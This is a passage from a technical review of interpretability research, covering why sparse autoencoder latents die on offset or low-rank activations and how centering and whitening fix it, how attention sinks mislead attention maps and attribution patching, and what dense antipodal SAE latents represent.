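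Standard simulated data would not have revealed the problem. In SynthSAEBench, by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, the offset of 0.5 is so small beside the average activation length of 28 that it would by itself give a γ of only 0.02. The actual value is higher, because the benchmark's features are never negative and each one therefore shifts the mean along its own direction. The benchmark's settings imply that the $i$-th most frequent feature is on in at most about $0.4/\sqrt{i}$ of samples, with a typical strength of at most 5. If the feature directions are nearly orthogonal, the squared length of the mean is at most about

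$$0.4^2 \times 5^2 \times \sum_{i=1}^{16{,}384} \frac{1}{i} \approx 41.$$

The mean then has a length of about 6, and γ is about 0.2. The features contribute roughly ten times as much to the mean as the offset does, but γ is still so low that the formula predicts almost no death by ReLU. Without the planted constant, Simon and colleagues' data would also have a γ of about 0.2. SynthSAEBench would need an offset of about 420 to match AlphaFold3, where γ is about 15.

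SAEs can still develop dead latents on SynthSAEBench, but for another reason. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found them mainly in two TopK-style designs that allowed only 15 active latents per sample. These latents activated occasionally, but too rarely to count as alive, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that training had settled in a poor local minimum. Even a complete fix for that problem could leave most latents dead in an SAE trained on AlphaFold3.

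### How well γ predicts death in real models

Simon and colleagues computed γ for 454 layers of 19 real models and compared it with the death rates of newly initialized SAEs. Without fitting anything to the data, they found a rank correlation of 0.82 for death by ReLU and 0.89 for death by TopK. Neighbouring layers tend to resemble each other, so this is weaker evidence than 454 independent cases, but the correlation also held within model families. In the motivating case, AlphaFold3, the formula predicts at γ = 15 that 98.4% of latents start out dead, and the observed rate was 98–99%.

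These correlations depend on measuring γ on normalized tokens. Multiplying a token's vector by 10 multiplies every latent's input by 10, so it doesn't change which latents rank highest. But when token vectors vary widely in length, they inflate $\|\sigma\|$ and make γ look too small. In DINOv3-7B, a vision model, normalizing each token raised γ by a median factor of 5.3. Without normalization, the model's layers with higher γ tended to have fewer dead latents (a correlation of −0.61).

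The formula also assumes that the signal is normally distributed. In layer 29 of ESM3 it has heavy tails, and the largest signal in 100,000 tokens was typically 8 standard deviations instead of the 4.3 expected from a normal distribution, so more latents get above zero. At γ = 10, raising $C$ from 4.26 to 8 lowers the predicted rate of death by ReLU from 34% to 21%. This drop is roughly the size of the formula's actual error, since some layers of ESM3 and a related model had 5–15% fewer latents dead by ReLU than it predicted.

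### Why training revives latents so slowly

Dead latents receive no gradient on their own weights, so they can revive only if something else in the SAE changes. Simon and colleagues followed this process on synthetic data.

Latents that are dead because TopK never selects them revive fairly quickly. The live latents that point along the mean first become very active to reconstruct it, and then their activations shrink. This lowers the activation needed to reach the top $k$, so TopK begins to select other latents. At γ = 20 this took about 200,000 training steps, and it happened even with the bias frozen.

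Latents that are dead by ReLU revive only if the bias learns the mean. With the bias frozen, they stayed dead permanently. With normal training, the outcome depended on γ:

- At γ = 5 or less, the bias reached about 99% of the mean within 200,000 steps.
- At γ = 20, it reached about 90% after 2 million steps.
- At γ = 30 or more, it reached 50–70% after 2 million steps, and 75–90% of all latents were still dead.

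The bias learns slowly partly because its gradient doesn't grow with the input. The gradient for an encoder weight is multiplied by the input value, so weights on outlier dimensions get very large gradients. The live latents therefore learn to reconstruct the mean before the bias does, which leaves little error to move the bias. When Simon and colleagues froze all the weights, the bias reached 99% of the mean in about 120,000 steps. When the weights were also learning, it reached only 87% after a million steps.

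Recovery time also depends on the absolute length of the mean, which γ doesn't measure. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 both have a γ of about 15, and about 98% of latents started out dead on each. But the mean is about 80,000 long in AlphaFold3 and 500 in ESM3. After the same amount of training, 98% were still dead on AlphaFold3 and 83% on ESM3. Length matters because optimizers such as Adam change each parameter by roughly the learning rate at every step. At a learning rate of 0.001, the highest that Simon and colleagues tried, 100,000 steps can move a bias entry by only about 100.

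The usual remedy for dead latents is an auxiliary loss that Gao and colleagues introduced with their TopK SAEs for GPT-2 and GPT-4. It trains dead latents to reconstruct the error that the live latents leave. Because it applies a ReLU first, it can act on latents that are dead because TopK never selects them, but latents whose pre-activations are always negative still get no gradient.

Latents that were dead by TopK revived on about the same schedule with and without the auxiliary loss. The loss helps by preventing a side effect, in which some live latents drop below zero as they shrink and become dead by ReLU. At γ = 20, these new deaths cancelled about half of the revivals without the loss, and the loss prevented nearly all of these deaths. At γ = 30, they cancelled almost all of the revivals with or without the loss. This explains why the loss helps on some models but barely helps on the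 worst ones, where most latents that are dead by ReLU were dead from the start.

### Mean-centering

If the mean causes the problem, subtracting it before training should solve it. Simon and colleagues did this by initializing $b_{\mathrm{pre}}$ to the center of the activations, which adds no computation at run time. On AlphaFold3, the share of latents dead at initialization fell from 98% to under 5%. On a middle layer of ESM3 with γ ≈ 8, about 75% of latents were dead at the end of training without centering. The auxiliary loss reduced this to about 25%, and centering reduced it to almost zero.

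The additional live latents were also useful. Simon and colleagues counted how many of 187 known biological concepts had at least one ESM3 latent that detected them with an F1 score above 0.7. An SAE with 8,192 latents captured 73 concepts without centering and 127 with it. A centered SAE with only 2,048 latents still captured 100. But a low death rate isn't enough by itself. JumpReLU SAEs with centering also had no dead latents on AlphaFold3, but more than 640 latents were active per token when the target was 64.

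The center has to be robust, because a few extreme tokens can distort the mean. Simon and colleagues used the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activation vectors. Using it instead of the mean made a large difference for two vision models and two versions of ModernBERT, a recent text encoder, but none for the other 15 of their 19 models. The table gives the share of latents dead at initialization in the layer where the two centers differed most.

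| Model | No centering | Arithmetic mean | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B | 57.6% | 91.7% | 0.0% |
| DINOv3-7B | 87.6% | 59.0% | 2.3% |
| ModernBERT | 55.1% | 89.0% | 0.0% |
| ModernBERT-Large | 34.5% | 88.3% | 0.0% |

In three of the four, subtracting the arithmetic mean was worse than subtracting nothing. It moved the typical token away from zero and so created the kind of offset it was supposed to remove.

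*Debugging Bird-MAE Activations*, a guide for SAE users from the OSU NLP Group, describes an independent case with a different fix. In Bird-MAE, a model trained on birdsong, one of the 1,024 dimensions had values between about 2,550 and 4,625, while the others mostly stayed within ±10. About 80% of the latents in a TopK SAE were dead from the start of training. The guide recommends recording activations after the LayerNorm that precedes the feed-forward block, where the learned scaling factor for the outlier dimension is close to zero. The fix worked, but it depends on that learned factor, because merely rescaling each token to a standard length doesn't remove a constant dimension. When Simon and colleagues tried rescaling alone on ESM3, about 20% of latents were still dead, and the SAE captured fewer concepts than with centering.

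### Whitening, and death from too few directions

Centering failed on the middle layer of only one model, the genomic model Evo1. It lowered the share of latents dead at initialization from 96% to 73%, and about 58% were still dead after training. Four of Evo1's 4,096 principal components account for 99% of the variance. Latents aligned with these directions have inputs that vary a lot, so they fill the top $k$ on every token. The other latents' inputs vary too little to reach the top $k$, even though their average is zero.

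PCA whitening removes this imbalance. It subtracts the mean, rotates the data onto its principal components and divides each component by its standard deviation:

$$x' = D^{-1/2} E^{\top} (x - \mu),$$

where the columns of $E$ are the principal components and $D$ is the diagonal matrix of their variances. Every direction then has the same variance. Whitening eliminated death at initialization on Evo1 and on every other model that Simon and colleagues tested. Standardizing each dimension separately was not enough, because it leaves the correlations between dimensions in place, and 49% of the latents on Evo1 were still dead.

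Simon and colleagues suggest whitening when the effective rank, a measure of how many directions share the variance, is below about 2% of the number of dimensions. This rule seems too cautious. Their table of the worst layer in each model includes eight layers below 2%, and in three of them at most 2.3% of latents were still dead after centering. In the other five, 20–73% were.

Whitening makes SAE reconstruction less accurate. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (Sarawatula and Klindt, 2025) compared SAEs with and without whitening on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. For TopK SAEs, the accuracy of single-latent probes rose from 0.754 to 0.809, while explained variance fell from 0.837 to 0.794. ReLU SAEs changed by similar amounts and also improved on two tests of how cleanly latents separate concepts. TopK SAEs showed no significant change on either test.

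Sarawatula and Klindt attribute the better latents to whitening making the sparsest solution coincide with the true features, which they demonstrated in a two-dimensional simulation. Simon and colleagues instead attribute them to a change in the loss, since errors in low-variance directions count for more after whitening. That can't be the explanation if Sarawatula and Klindt trained as they describe, because they converted each reconstruction back to the original scale before computing the error. Only the encoding and the sparsity constraint used whitened data.

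### How much of this applies to language models

The severe cases are all protein, vision and genomic models. Simon and colleagues report that 50–95% of latents go unused in many networks, especially in biology and vision, but they could train SAEs without dead latents on every language model in their suite. In the worst layers, 33% of latents were dead at initialization on GPT-2 and 68% on ModernBERT, and centering brought both figures to zero. But the suite's largest language model is Pythia-410M, so the result may not hold for models the size of Llama or Qwen.

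SAEs on large language models can have many dead latents, but the known cases don't suggest that outlier dimensions are the cause. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead without countermeasures. They also cite another team's SAE in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive. Their own largest SAE, which had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4's activations, had only 7% dead latents when they used the auxiliary loss and initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder. They say the problem grows with dictionary size, whereas the formulas for γ depend on dictionary size only through $k/n$.

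Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, studied SAEs that read the output of attention blocks in Llama-3.1-8B. The variance of these outputs is spread over fewer directions than that of the residual stream, with an effective rank of about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with about 90% for the residual stream. Across layers and types of activation, SAEs had more dead latents where the effective rank was lower. To reduce the number of dead latents, Wang, Ge and colleagues initialized all latents inside the subspace that holds most of the variance and used an optimizer that does not update the momentum of inactive latents. In an SAE with a million latents, this reduced the share of dead latents from 87% to below 1%.

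At that size, the new starting point alone left more dead latents than the auxiliary loss did, so part of the problem came from the optimizer. Wang and colleagues say they have shown a correlation between low rank and dead latents, and that the cause is unresolved. An effective rank of 60% is also far from Evo1's 0.07%, and on Evo1 Wang and colleagues' method worked only when Simon and colleagues confined all 8,192 latents to one or two dimensions.

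## Attention sinks and the reading of attention

In trained models, many of the largest attention weights point to an attention sink, so a large weight doesn't reliably show that information moved between two tokens. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, argue that a sink is a token that contributes little relative to the attention it receives, and that high attention alone doesn't make a token a sink. Sinks are easy to misread because attention weights look easier to interpret than the activation vectors that probes and sparse autoencoders read, since each weight is a number between 0 and 1 that connects two known tokens.

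### Sink score and sink rate

Most papers use the same two measures. In one head, the sink score of token $k$ is the average attention that it receives from all $T$ positions in the text. The sink rate of a layer is the share of its $H$ heads in which that score reaches a threshold $\tau$:

$$\mathrm{score}_k^{(h)} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} a_{tk}^{(h)}, \qquad \mathrm{rate}_k = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\mathrm{score}_k^{(h)} \ge \tau\right].$$

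Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.3. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) usually uses the same value but averages over all layers.

A threshold of 0.3 is too low for short prompts. The first token can attend only to itself, so it gives itself a weight of 1, and every later position can attend to it too. In a prompt of $T$ tokens, a head that spreads its attention evenly therefore gives the first token a score of $(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{T})/T$. This score is 0.013 for 512 tokens but 0.34 for 8 tokens, so the head would count as a sink head on the shorter prompt.

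With a stricter threshold of 0.8, Barbero and colleagues still counted 46% of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B as sink heads, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model.

### From a massive activation to a sink

In many models, the sink starts when an early feed-forward block writes a massive activation to the first token. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, for example, that token might have values of 2,000 and −1,000 in two dimensions and about 1 in the rest. Sun and colleagues describe how normalization then turns the token into a target for attention.

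1. RMSNorm divides the vector by its length, about 2,237, and multiplies it by $\sqrt{4096} = 64$. The two large values become 57 and −29, and all the others shrink to about 0.03. The vector is now effectively sparse, and no entry can exceed 64, however large the original values were.
2. Another spiking token might have values of 1,000 and −500. After normalization these also become 57 and −29, because the ratio between them is the same.
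3. Each head multiplies this vector by its key matrix. Only two rows of the matrix matter, so the key is about 57 times one row minus 29 times the other. It barely changes from one text to the next.
4. In some heads, the queries of most tokens have a larger dot product with this fixed key than with the keys of ordinary tokens. The softmax then gives most of the attention to the spiking token.

Sun and colleagues illustrate the last step with a two-dimensional plot of queries and keys. Such plots distort distances, so their training experiments are better evidence. If a sink requires a key that is well separated from the others, heads with few dimensions should form sinks less often. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with the same total attention size but different head dimensions. The sink rate was 11% with 512 heads of 8 dimensions each and 46% with 32 heads of 128 dimensions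 each.

The value vector, which determines what the head adds to the residual stream, is also nearly constant. The model can easily learn to make it small, which normalization doesn't do, because only the rows of the value matrix for the spiking dimensions need to be small or cancel out. When the value is small, a head that attends almost entirely to such a token adds almost nothing. Otherwise, the head adds roughly the same vector every time, like a bias, which may affect the model's output but carries no information about the text.

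Attention sinks can form without a massive activation. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B loses its sinks when its massive activation is removed, but Sun and colleagues trained models with other kinds of normalization, and these formed sinks with much smaller activations.

### What sinks are for

The simplest account is that a sink lets a head contribute almost nothing when its usual operation doesn't apply, since softmax forces its attention weights to sum to one. Barbero and colleagues looked at a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and to BOS otherwise. In their example, the BOS token had the smallest value vector and the apostrophe had the largest. This fits the account, because attending to a token with a small value vector adds little to the head's output, but it's evidence from only one head.

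Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more broadly in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* by removing one head at a time from Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, hardly changed when they removed a head with a high sink score, but sometimes fell when they removed one with a low score.

But a head that is off on one test may still be useful on other text. Sok and colleagues also measured the sink scores on MMLU, where a head like the apostrophe head would probably be idle most of the time. When they pruned 25% of Llama-3.1-8B by sink score, average accuracy on eight multiple-choice benchmarks fell only from 67.3% to 63.1%. Perplexity on ordinary text, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, rose from 7.7 to 20.6, so some of the pruned heads were evidently useful there.

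Barbero and colleagues propose a more global purpose. Each attention layer mixes information between tokens, and too much mixing over many layers would make the tokens' vectors hard to tell apart. They derive a limit on how strongly a change in token $i$'s initial vector can affect token $j$'s vector after $L$ layers:

$$\left\|\frac{\partial x_j^{(L)}}{\partial x_i^{(0)}}\right\| \le C^L \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j} \bar a^{(L)} \cdots \bar a^{(1)}.$$

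Each $\bar a$ is the attention weight on one step of a path from $i$ to $j$, summed over heads, with an extra term for steps that stay at the same position. $C$ limits how much any layer can amplify a change. Attention to BOS isn't on any path from a later token $i$, so a stronger sink lowers the bound on how much $i$ can affect $j$.

They then changed one word of a prompt in Gemma 7B, for instance "greatest" to "best". The change spread much further through the other tokens' vectors when they left out BOS. This fits the account, but leaving out BOS may disrupt the model in other ways. The limit also treats attention weights as fixed, although changing a word can change them.

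Sun and colleagues instead argue that sinks help heads focus on nearby tokens by absorbing attention that would otherwise go to distant ones. They tested this by computing the training loss only at certain positions. When these included the start of the text, the sink rate was between 42% and 46%, whether the maximum length was 256 or 4,096 tokens. The rate fell to 13% when they left out the first 1,024 positions, with no change in perplexity, and to 1.2% when they left out the first 2,048.

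This is hard to explain if over-mixing is the main reason for sinks, because mixing should be worst in long contexts. Barbero and colleagues did find the pattern their account predicts, with almost no sinks in models trained on 128-token contexts and more in models trained on longer ones. However, these models had only 120 million parameters and were trained on 5 billion tokens, compared with 100 billion for Sun and colleagues' models.

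The three accounts are compatible, since a head that is switched off doesn't mix anything and ignores distant tokens. The off-switch account has the most direct support. The other two are better understood as reasons why a model would learn to switch heads off.

### Removing BOS at inference

Barbero and colleagues also trained small models with different uses of BOS and tested each with and without BOS. Training sequences contained several documents, and in some models a mask stopped tokens from attending to other documents.

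| Training | Sink rate with BOS | Sink rate without BOS | Loss with BOS | Loss without BOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cross-document mask, end markers only | 65.1% | 65.2% | 2.69 | 2.70 |
| No cross-document mask, BOS always first | 90.8% | 0.05% | 2.69 | 7.56 |
| Cross-document mask, BOS before each document | 83.3% | 50.2% | 2.67 | 2.68 |
| Cross-document mask, BOS always first | 90.6% | 0.0% | 2.67 | 7.78 |

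When BOS was removed, models trained with it always in first position lost their sinks and nearly all their ability to predict text. The other models used whatever token came first as the sink. This result shows that a model can depend on BOS, but it doesn't establish which account of sinks is right.

The number of sinks is also a poor guide to how good a model is. In the third row, removing BOS eliminated two-fifths of the sink heads but raised the loss by only 0.01. Another model, trained with the mask but with only end markers, had a sink rate of 28% and a loss of 2.67, as good as any in the table.

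Including BOS can also change which circuit a researcher finds. If a prompt begins "John and Mary went to the store" without BOS, "John" is the first token and will usually get the massive activation, so later heads can hardly read the name from that position. Adding BOS keeps "John" readable. Omitting BOS should matter less for a prompt that begins "When John and Mary", because only "When" becomes hard to read. This is inferred from the mechanism rather than from a direct comparison of circuits, but it is a good reason to report whether prompts included BOS.

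### Misleading attention maps

A head might give BOS a weight of 0.98 and a content token a weight of 0.02. If the value vector of BOS has length 0.1 and that of the content token has length 10, BOS adds a vector of length 0.098 to the output and the content token adds one of length 0.2. An attention map would still show a head that reads almost nothing but BOS.

The usual correction is to weight attention by the length of the value vector,

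$$c_{tj} = a_{tj}\,\|v_j\|,$$

preferably after the head's output projection, since that is what enters the residual stream. This removes most of the undeserved credit, but it still isn't a measure of importance. Large contributions from two tokens can cancel, and a long vector may point in a direction that doesn't affect the answer.

Attention rollout makes the problem worse. It is meant to trace information across layers by averaging each layer's attention matrix with the identity matrix, which stands for the residual connection, and multiplying the results together. Suppose every token after BOS gives 90% of its attention to BOS in every layer. At each layer, half of a token's credit for the output stays where it is and 90% of the other half moves to BOS, so 55% remains on tokens other than BOS. BOS attends only to itself, so credit that reaches it never leaves. After 12 layers, $0.55^{12}$,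 or less than 0.1%, remains on the other tokens combined. Rollout would attribute the output almost entirely to BOS, which is the same in every prompt.

Simply deleting the sink from the calculation creates a different problem. There are two ways to do it:

- Set the sink's weight to zero after the softmax. The other weights stay the same, and the head loses only the sink's small contribution.
- Block the sink before the softmax, or rescale the remaining weights so that they sum to one. Every other weight then grows by a factor of $1/(1 - 0.98) = 50$. The content token's weight rises from 0.02 to 1, and its contribution from 0.2 to 10.

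The second method makes a nearly inactive head very active. If the model's output then changes a lot, the cause may be the amplified content token rather than anything BOS contributed.

### Saturated attention and attribution patching

Sinks also cause attribution patching to miss important components. Suppose the metric $M$ rises by 1 for each unit of attention on the content token, and the sink has no effect on $M$. The head again gives 0.98 of its attention to the sink and 0.02 to the content token. Patching the content token's key then raises that token's pre-softmax attention score by 6.

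Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, give the gradient in a convenient form. Write $e_j$ for the attention score of token $j$, $a_j$ for its weight, and $u_j$ for the rate at which $M$ changes with that weight. Then

$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial e_j} = a_j \sum_{k \ne j} a_k\,(u_j - u_k).$$

Here that is $0.02 \times 0.98 \times (1 - 0) = 0.0196$, so attribution patching estimates a change of $6 \times 0.0196 \approx 0.12$. The true new weight is

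$$\frac{0.02\,e^6}{0.02\,e^6 + 0.98} \approx 0.89,$$

so the true change is 0.87, about seven times the estimate. The gradient is small because the softmax is saturated, meaning that small changes to the scores hardly affect the weights. The patch is large enough to leave that flat region, but the gradient can't detect this.

The error depends on how much attention the sink takes before the patch:

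| Sink's weight | Content token's weight | Linear estimate | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.87 |
| 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.45 |

The estimate is somewhat too high with a weak sink and far too low with a strong one. The error also depends on the direction of the patch. If the patch starts from the prompt on which the content token has a weight of 0.89 and lowers that token's score by 6, the estimated drop is 0.58, much closer to the true drop of 0.87.

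These misses are more harmful than overestimates because researchers usually rank components by attribution patching and then check only the top ones with exact patching. This catches overestimated components but not the ones that attribution patching missed.

### How AtP* repairs the estimate

Kramár and colleagues fix this in AtP*, their improved version of attribution patching. For a query or key, they recompute the softmax with the patched value and use the gradient only from the attention weights onward:

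$$\hat\Delta = (a_{\text{patched}} - a_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \nabla_a M.$$

In the example, the recomputed change in weight is 0.87 and the gradient with respect to that weight is 1, so the estimate is exact. A patched query changes one row of attention weights, while a patched key can change the weights at every later position. Even so, correcting all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

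They tested the repair on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In one test, Pythia-12B had to name the country a city is in, with Barcelona in one prompt and Beijing in the other. Plain attribution patching ranked many important queries and keys far too low. Patching many of these changed some attention weight a lot, as saturation would predict. Recomputing the softmax corrected most of the misses.

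Kramár and colleagues didn't separate saturation on BOS from saturation on other tokens, and a head that puts 0.98 of its attention on a meaningful word has the same problem. But all their single-pair prompts began with BOS, which heads could use as a sink, so sinks probably account for much of the saturation they found.

AtP* also includes a fix for components whose direct effect on the output nearly cancels their effect through later layers. A small error in either part can make the estimated total close to zero. The fix blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates, which requires an extra backward pass per layer. The fix helps less when researchers average over many prompt pairs, because the cancellation tends to be specific to one pair.

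### What the repair leaves out

AtP* recomputes only the softmax that the query or key feeds into directly. If a patched head changes the queries of a later head whose attention is saturated on BOS, the gradient through that later softmax is still too small. Zhang and Wang found that most of the error comes from the rest of the network, so they call earlier repairs, including AtP*, structurally incomplete.

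This evidence doesn't test AtP* itself. The comparison leaves out AtP* because the method works at a different granularity, and the measurements of local curvature concern feed-forward neurons. In any case, AtP* computes the new attention weights exactly rather than estimating the curvature of the softmax.

Zhang and Wang instead add a second-order term to the linear estimate, using the curvature of the whole network. In the worked example, this raises the estimate from 0.12 to 0.46. Splitting the patch into five steps and correcting each one gives 0.90, close to the true 0.87. For the five heads that matter most when GPT-2 completes a sentence with the right name, the average error fell from 18% to 12% with one step and to 3% with five. In Pythia-410M, one step raised the error from 22% to 47%, but five steps lowered it to 18%. Five steps take ten backward passes per head, so Zhang and Wang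 suggest correcting only the heads whose estimates look unreliable.

One GPT-2 head that detects repeated tokens ranks 7th by its true effect, but attribution patching underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. The second-order correction moved it up to 12th.

Neither repair helps when exact patching is itself misleading. Edin and colleagues describe a head that splits its attention equally between two tokens with the same value vector. Blocking either token moves its attention to the other and leaves the output unchanged, but blocking both changes the output. In the gradient formula, the difference $u_j - u_k$ is zero, so the linear estimate, like exact patching, shows no effect for either attention score. Sinks could easily produce this pattern, because BOS and a spiking full stop have nearly the same key and value. A researcher who blocks only one of them may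 learn very little about what the pair does.

To fix this, they compute the softmax gradient as if attention were spread more evenly, which approximates the effect of changing several scores at once. Combined with two other changes to the gradient, this gave the best results on the circuit-finding part of a standard interpretability benchmark. Zhang and Wang found that the same method estimated the effect of single heads less accurately than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. That isn't surprising, since the method estimates a different quantity.

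### Compiled attention and sparse attention

Attention saturates even more completely in compiled models. When a head in a Tracr model selects nothing, BOS scores 50 points above every other token. A patch that makes the head select a token raises that token's score by 100 and its weight from about $e^{-50}$ to almost 1. Attribution patching would estimate the change in weight at about $2 \times 10^{-20}$, so a test on a compiled model should easily catch this failure.

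Other hand-built transformers use similar attention. *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (2024) designs heads that average over their highest-scoring positions, and proves that ordinary softmax can approximate this with scaled-up queries and keys. In such models, the designer knows what each attention pattern means. In a trained model, the same weight of 0.98 on the first token could mean that a head is idle, that it adds a useful constant, or that the first word matters.

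Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, tried to make trained attention cleaner. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and OLMo-7B with a mask $A$ of zeros and ones, so that a head computes

$$\bigl[A \odot \mathrm{softmax}(QK^{\top}/\sqrt{d})\bigr]V.$$

Training minimizes the number of attention connections the mask keeps while holding the loss near its original level. The weights don't have to sum to one after masking, so a head can attend to nothing. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its attention connections, and its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50.

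In ordinary GPT-2, attention to BOS rises after the early layers and stays high. In the sparse version, BOS receives attention mainly in the first three layers and almost none from layer 5 on (counting from 0). The off-switch account predicts this drop, but the drop may overstate how much changed inside the softmax. BOS could still take most of the softmax weight before the mask removes it, and the other tokens' weights would remain small.

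The sparse models also had smaller circuits. Draye and colleagues needed 61 heads to explain 90% of the original GPT-2's preference for the right answer on a letter-copying task, and 9 heads in the sparse version. Across tasks and both models, the sparse circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections between tokens.

Losing the sink probably doesn't explain all of this, because training removed nearly every other connection as well. The smaller circuits also belong to a changed model. In GPT-2, only about 40–50% of the most important heads were the same before and after this training, so the sparse circuit is at best a partial guide to how the original model does the task.

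## Positional and other densely active features

A model can use the first token to track its position in a text. If a head spreads its attention evenly, the first token gets a weight of 1/10 at the tenth token and 1/100 at the hundredth, so the head's output changes with position. Tracr's models count tokens in much the same way. Position matters at every token, so a model can benefit from keeping it in the residual stream all the time. But sparse autoencoders are built for features that are off most of the time, and the simulated data of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso contains only such features.

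### How position gets into the residual stream

GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding, so its residual stream contains position from the start. Most current models instead use rotary embeddings, which add nothing to the residual stream. They rotate each query and key by an angle proportional to its position, so the attention score depends on the distance between the two tokens.

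Rotary embeddings can keep position and content fairly separate. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) studied a small model that uses them and whose attention layers compress the residual stream into a 128-dimensional vector. The compressed vector kept 99–100% of the information about entities that probes could find. Probes that sorted tokens into 16 position bins were only 13–22% accurate. The paper calls this near chance, but chance is about 6%, so some positional information evidently remained.

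The causal mask is one source of positional information. The tenth token can attend to ten tokens and the hundredth to a hundred, so the output of any head that averages over them depends on position. Position can therefore appear in the residual stream even in a model like Gemma 2, which has only rotary embeddings.

### Removing the dense directions

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues tested whether dense latents come from the model or from SAE training. They trained a TopK SAE on the last layer of Gemma 2 2B and found the subspace that its dense latents span. They then zeroed that subspace in the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left.

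The new SAE learned almost no dense latents, though it should have developed its own if they were just a by-product of training. Removing the subspace of an equal number of non-dense latents had no such effect. The results were the same with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. In these SAEs, the number of dense latents leveled off within about 100,000 training steps, so longer training wouldn't have removed them.

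This is good evidence that something in the activations causes dense latents. It is weaker evidence about individual latents, because removing the subspace would also remove any strong direction in it that the SAE represents badly.

### Two latents for one signed line

Most of the very dense latents come in pairs that point in opposite directions. To measure this, Sun and colleagues gave each latent $i$ an antipodality score,

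$$s_i = \max_{j \ne i}\; \cos(e_i, e_j)\,\cos(d_i, d_j),$$

where $e$ is the direction a latent reads and $d$ the direction it writes. If two latents have cosines of −0.95 for reading and −0.97 for writing, the score is 0.92. (Two near-copies would also score high, but no such copies turned up.) Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The trend also held in GPT-2, in an earlier layer of Gemma, and for both TopK and JumpReLU SAEs. A workshop abstract, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, adds that the two members of a pair are never active together.

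The pairs arise because latents can't be negative. Suppose a signal $x$ is uniformly distributed between −2 and 2 along one direction. A single latent could represent it by storing $x + 2$, with the bias subtracting the 2. Its average activation would be 2. A pair that stores $\max(0, x)$ and $\max(0, -x)$ has a combined average of only 1, so an L1 penalty favours the pair. Both latents can also switch off when $x$ is close to zero, which frees one of the $k$ active slots in a TopK SAE for another latent.

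The drawback is that each latent represents only part of the feature. Zeroing one latent removes the signal on some tokens but not others, so removing it on all of them requires removing the direction.

One remedy is to allow negative activations. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, proposed an SAE that keeps the $k$ activations with the largest absolute values. One of its latents was positive for "man" and negative for "woman". They report better reconstruction than TopK and JumpReLU in tests on four language models. But *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that the same design reduced reconstruction error by around 30–40% compared with TopK on synthetic data, and increased it on activations from a trained language model and a trained vision model. The paper suggests that differences in training may explain the conflict with the *AbsTopK* results.

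### What the dense latents represent

Sun and colleagues then sorted the dense latents into six classes, using the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, which have about 16,000 latents per layer. They chose the cutoffs by judgement and don't consider the tests perfect.

| Class | Test | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Rank correlation with distance from a text boundary above 0.4 in size | Sentence and paragraph position mostly before layer 10, position in the context throughout |
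| Context-binding | More than 75% of the changes under steering go in the right direction | Middle layers |
| Near-nullspace | More than 20% of the encoder weight lies in the 10 directions that the output weights read most weakly | Last layers |
| Alphabet | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it most promotes or suppresses share a first letter | Final layer |
| Meaningful-word | Predictable from whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb (AUROC above 0.75) | Early layers |
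| Principal component | Cosine similarity with PC1 above 0.75 | One antipodal pair in most layers |

In the final layer, 114 latents passed the alphabet test, and 21 of these were dense. Those 21 make up 20% of the layer's dense latents, so the layer has about 105. Near-nullspace latents make up another 40%. Each dense latent is active on more than 10% of tokens, so on average more than ten are active on each token. Across all layers, however, the six classes cover less than half of the dense latents.

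To find position latents, Sun and colleagues projected the residual stream onto each dense latent's decoder direction in 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens. They then computed the rank correlation between the projection and the distance from the start of the text, the last newline and the last full stop. Rank correlation doesn't require a linear relationship, so a signal that falls as 1/10, 1/50, 1/100 still has a correlation of −1 with position. One paragraph latent in layer 5 ignored newlines that the experimenters had inserted only for formatting, so it seems to track real paragraph breaks. But full stops and newlines often occur together, which makes sentence and paragraph position hard to distinguish, and some latents may mix the two.

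**Context-binding latents.** Some pairs in the middle layers stay active over long stretches of text but respond to different things in different texts. A pair in layer 12 separated facts about casinos from a search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues suggest that such a direction works like a register that holds the current topic.

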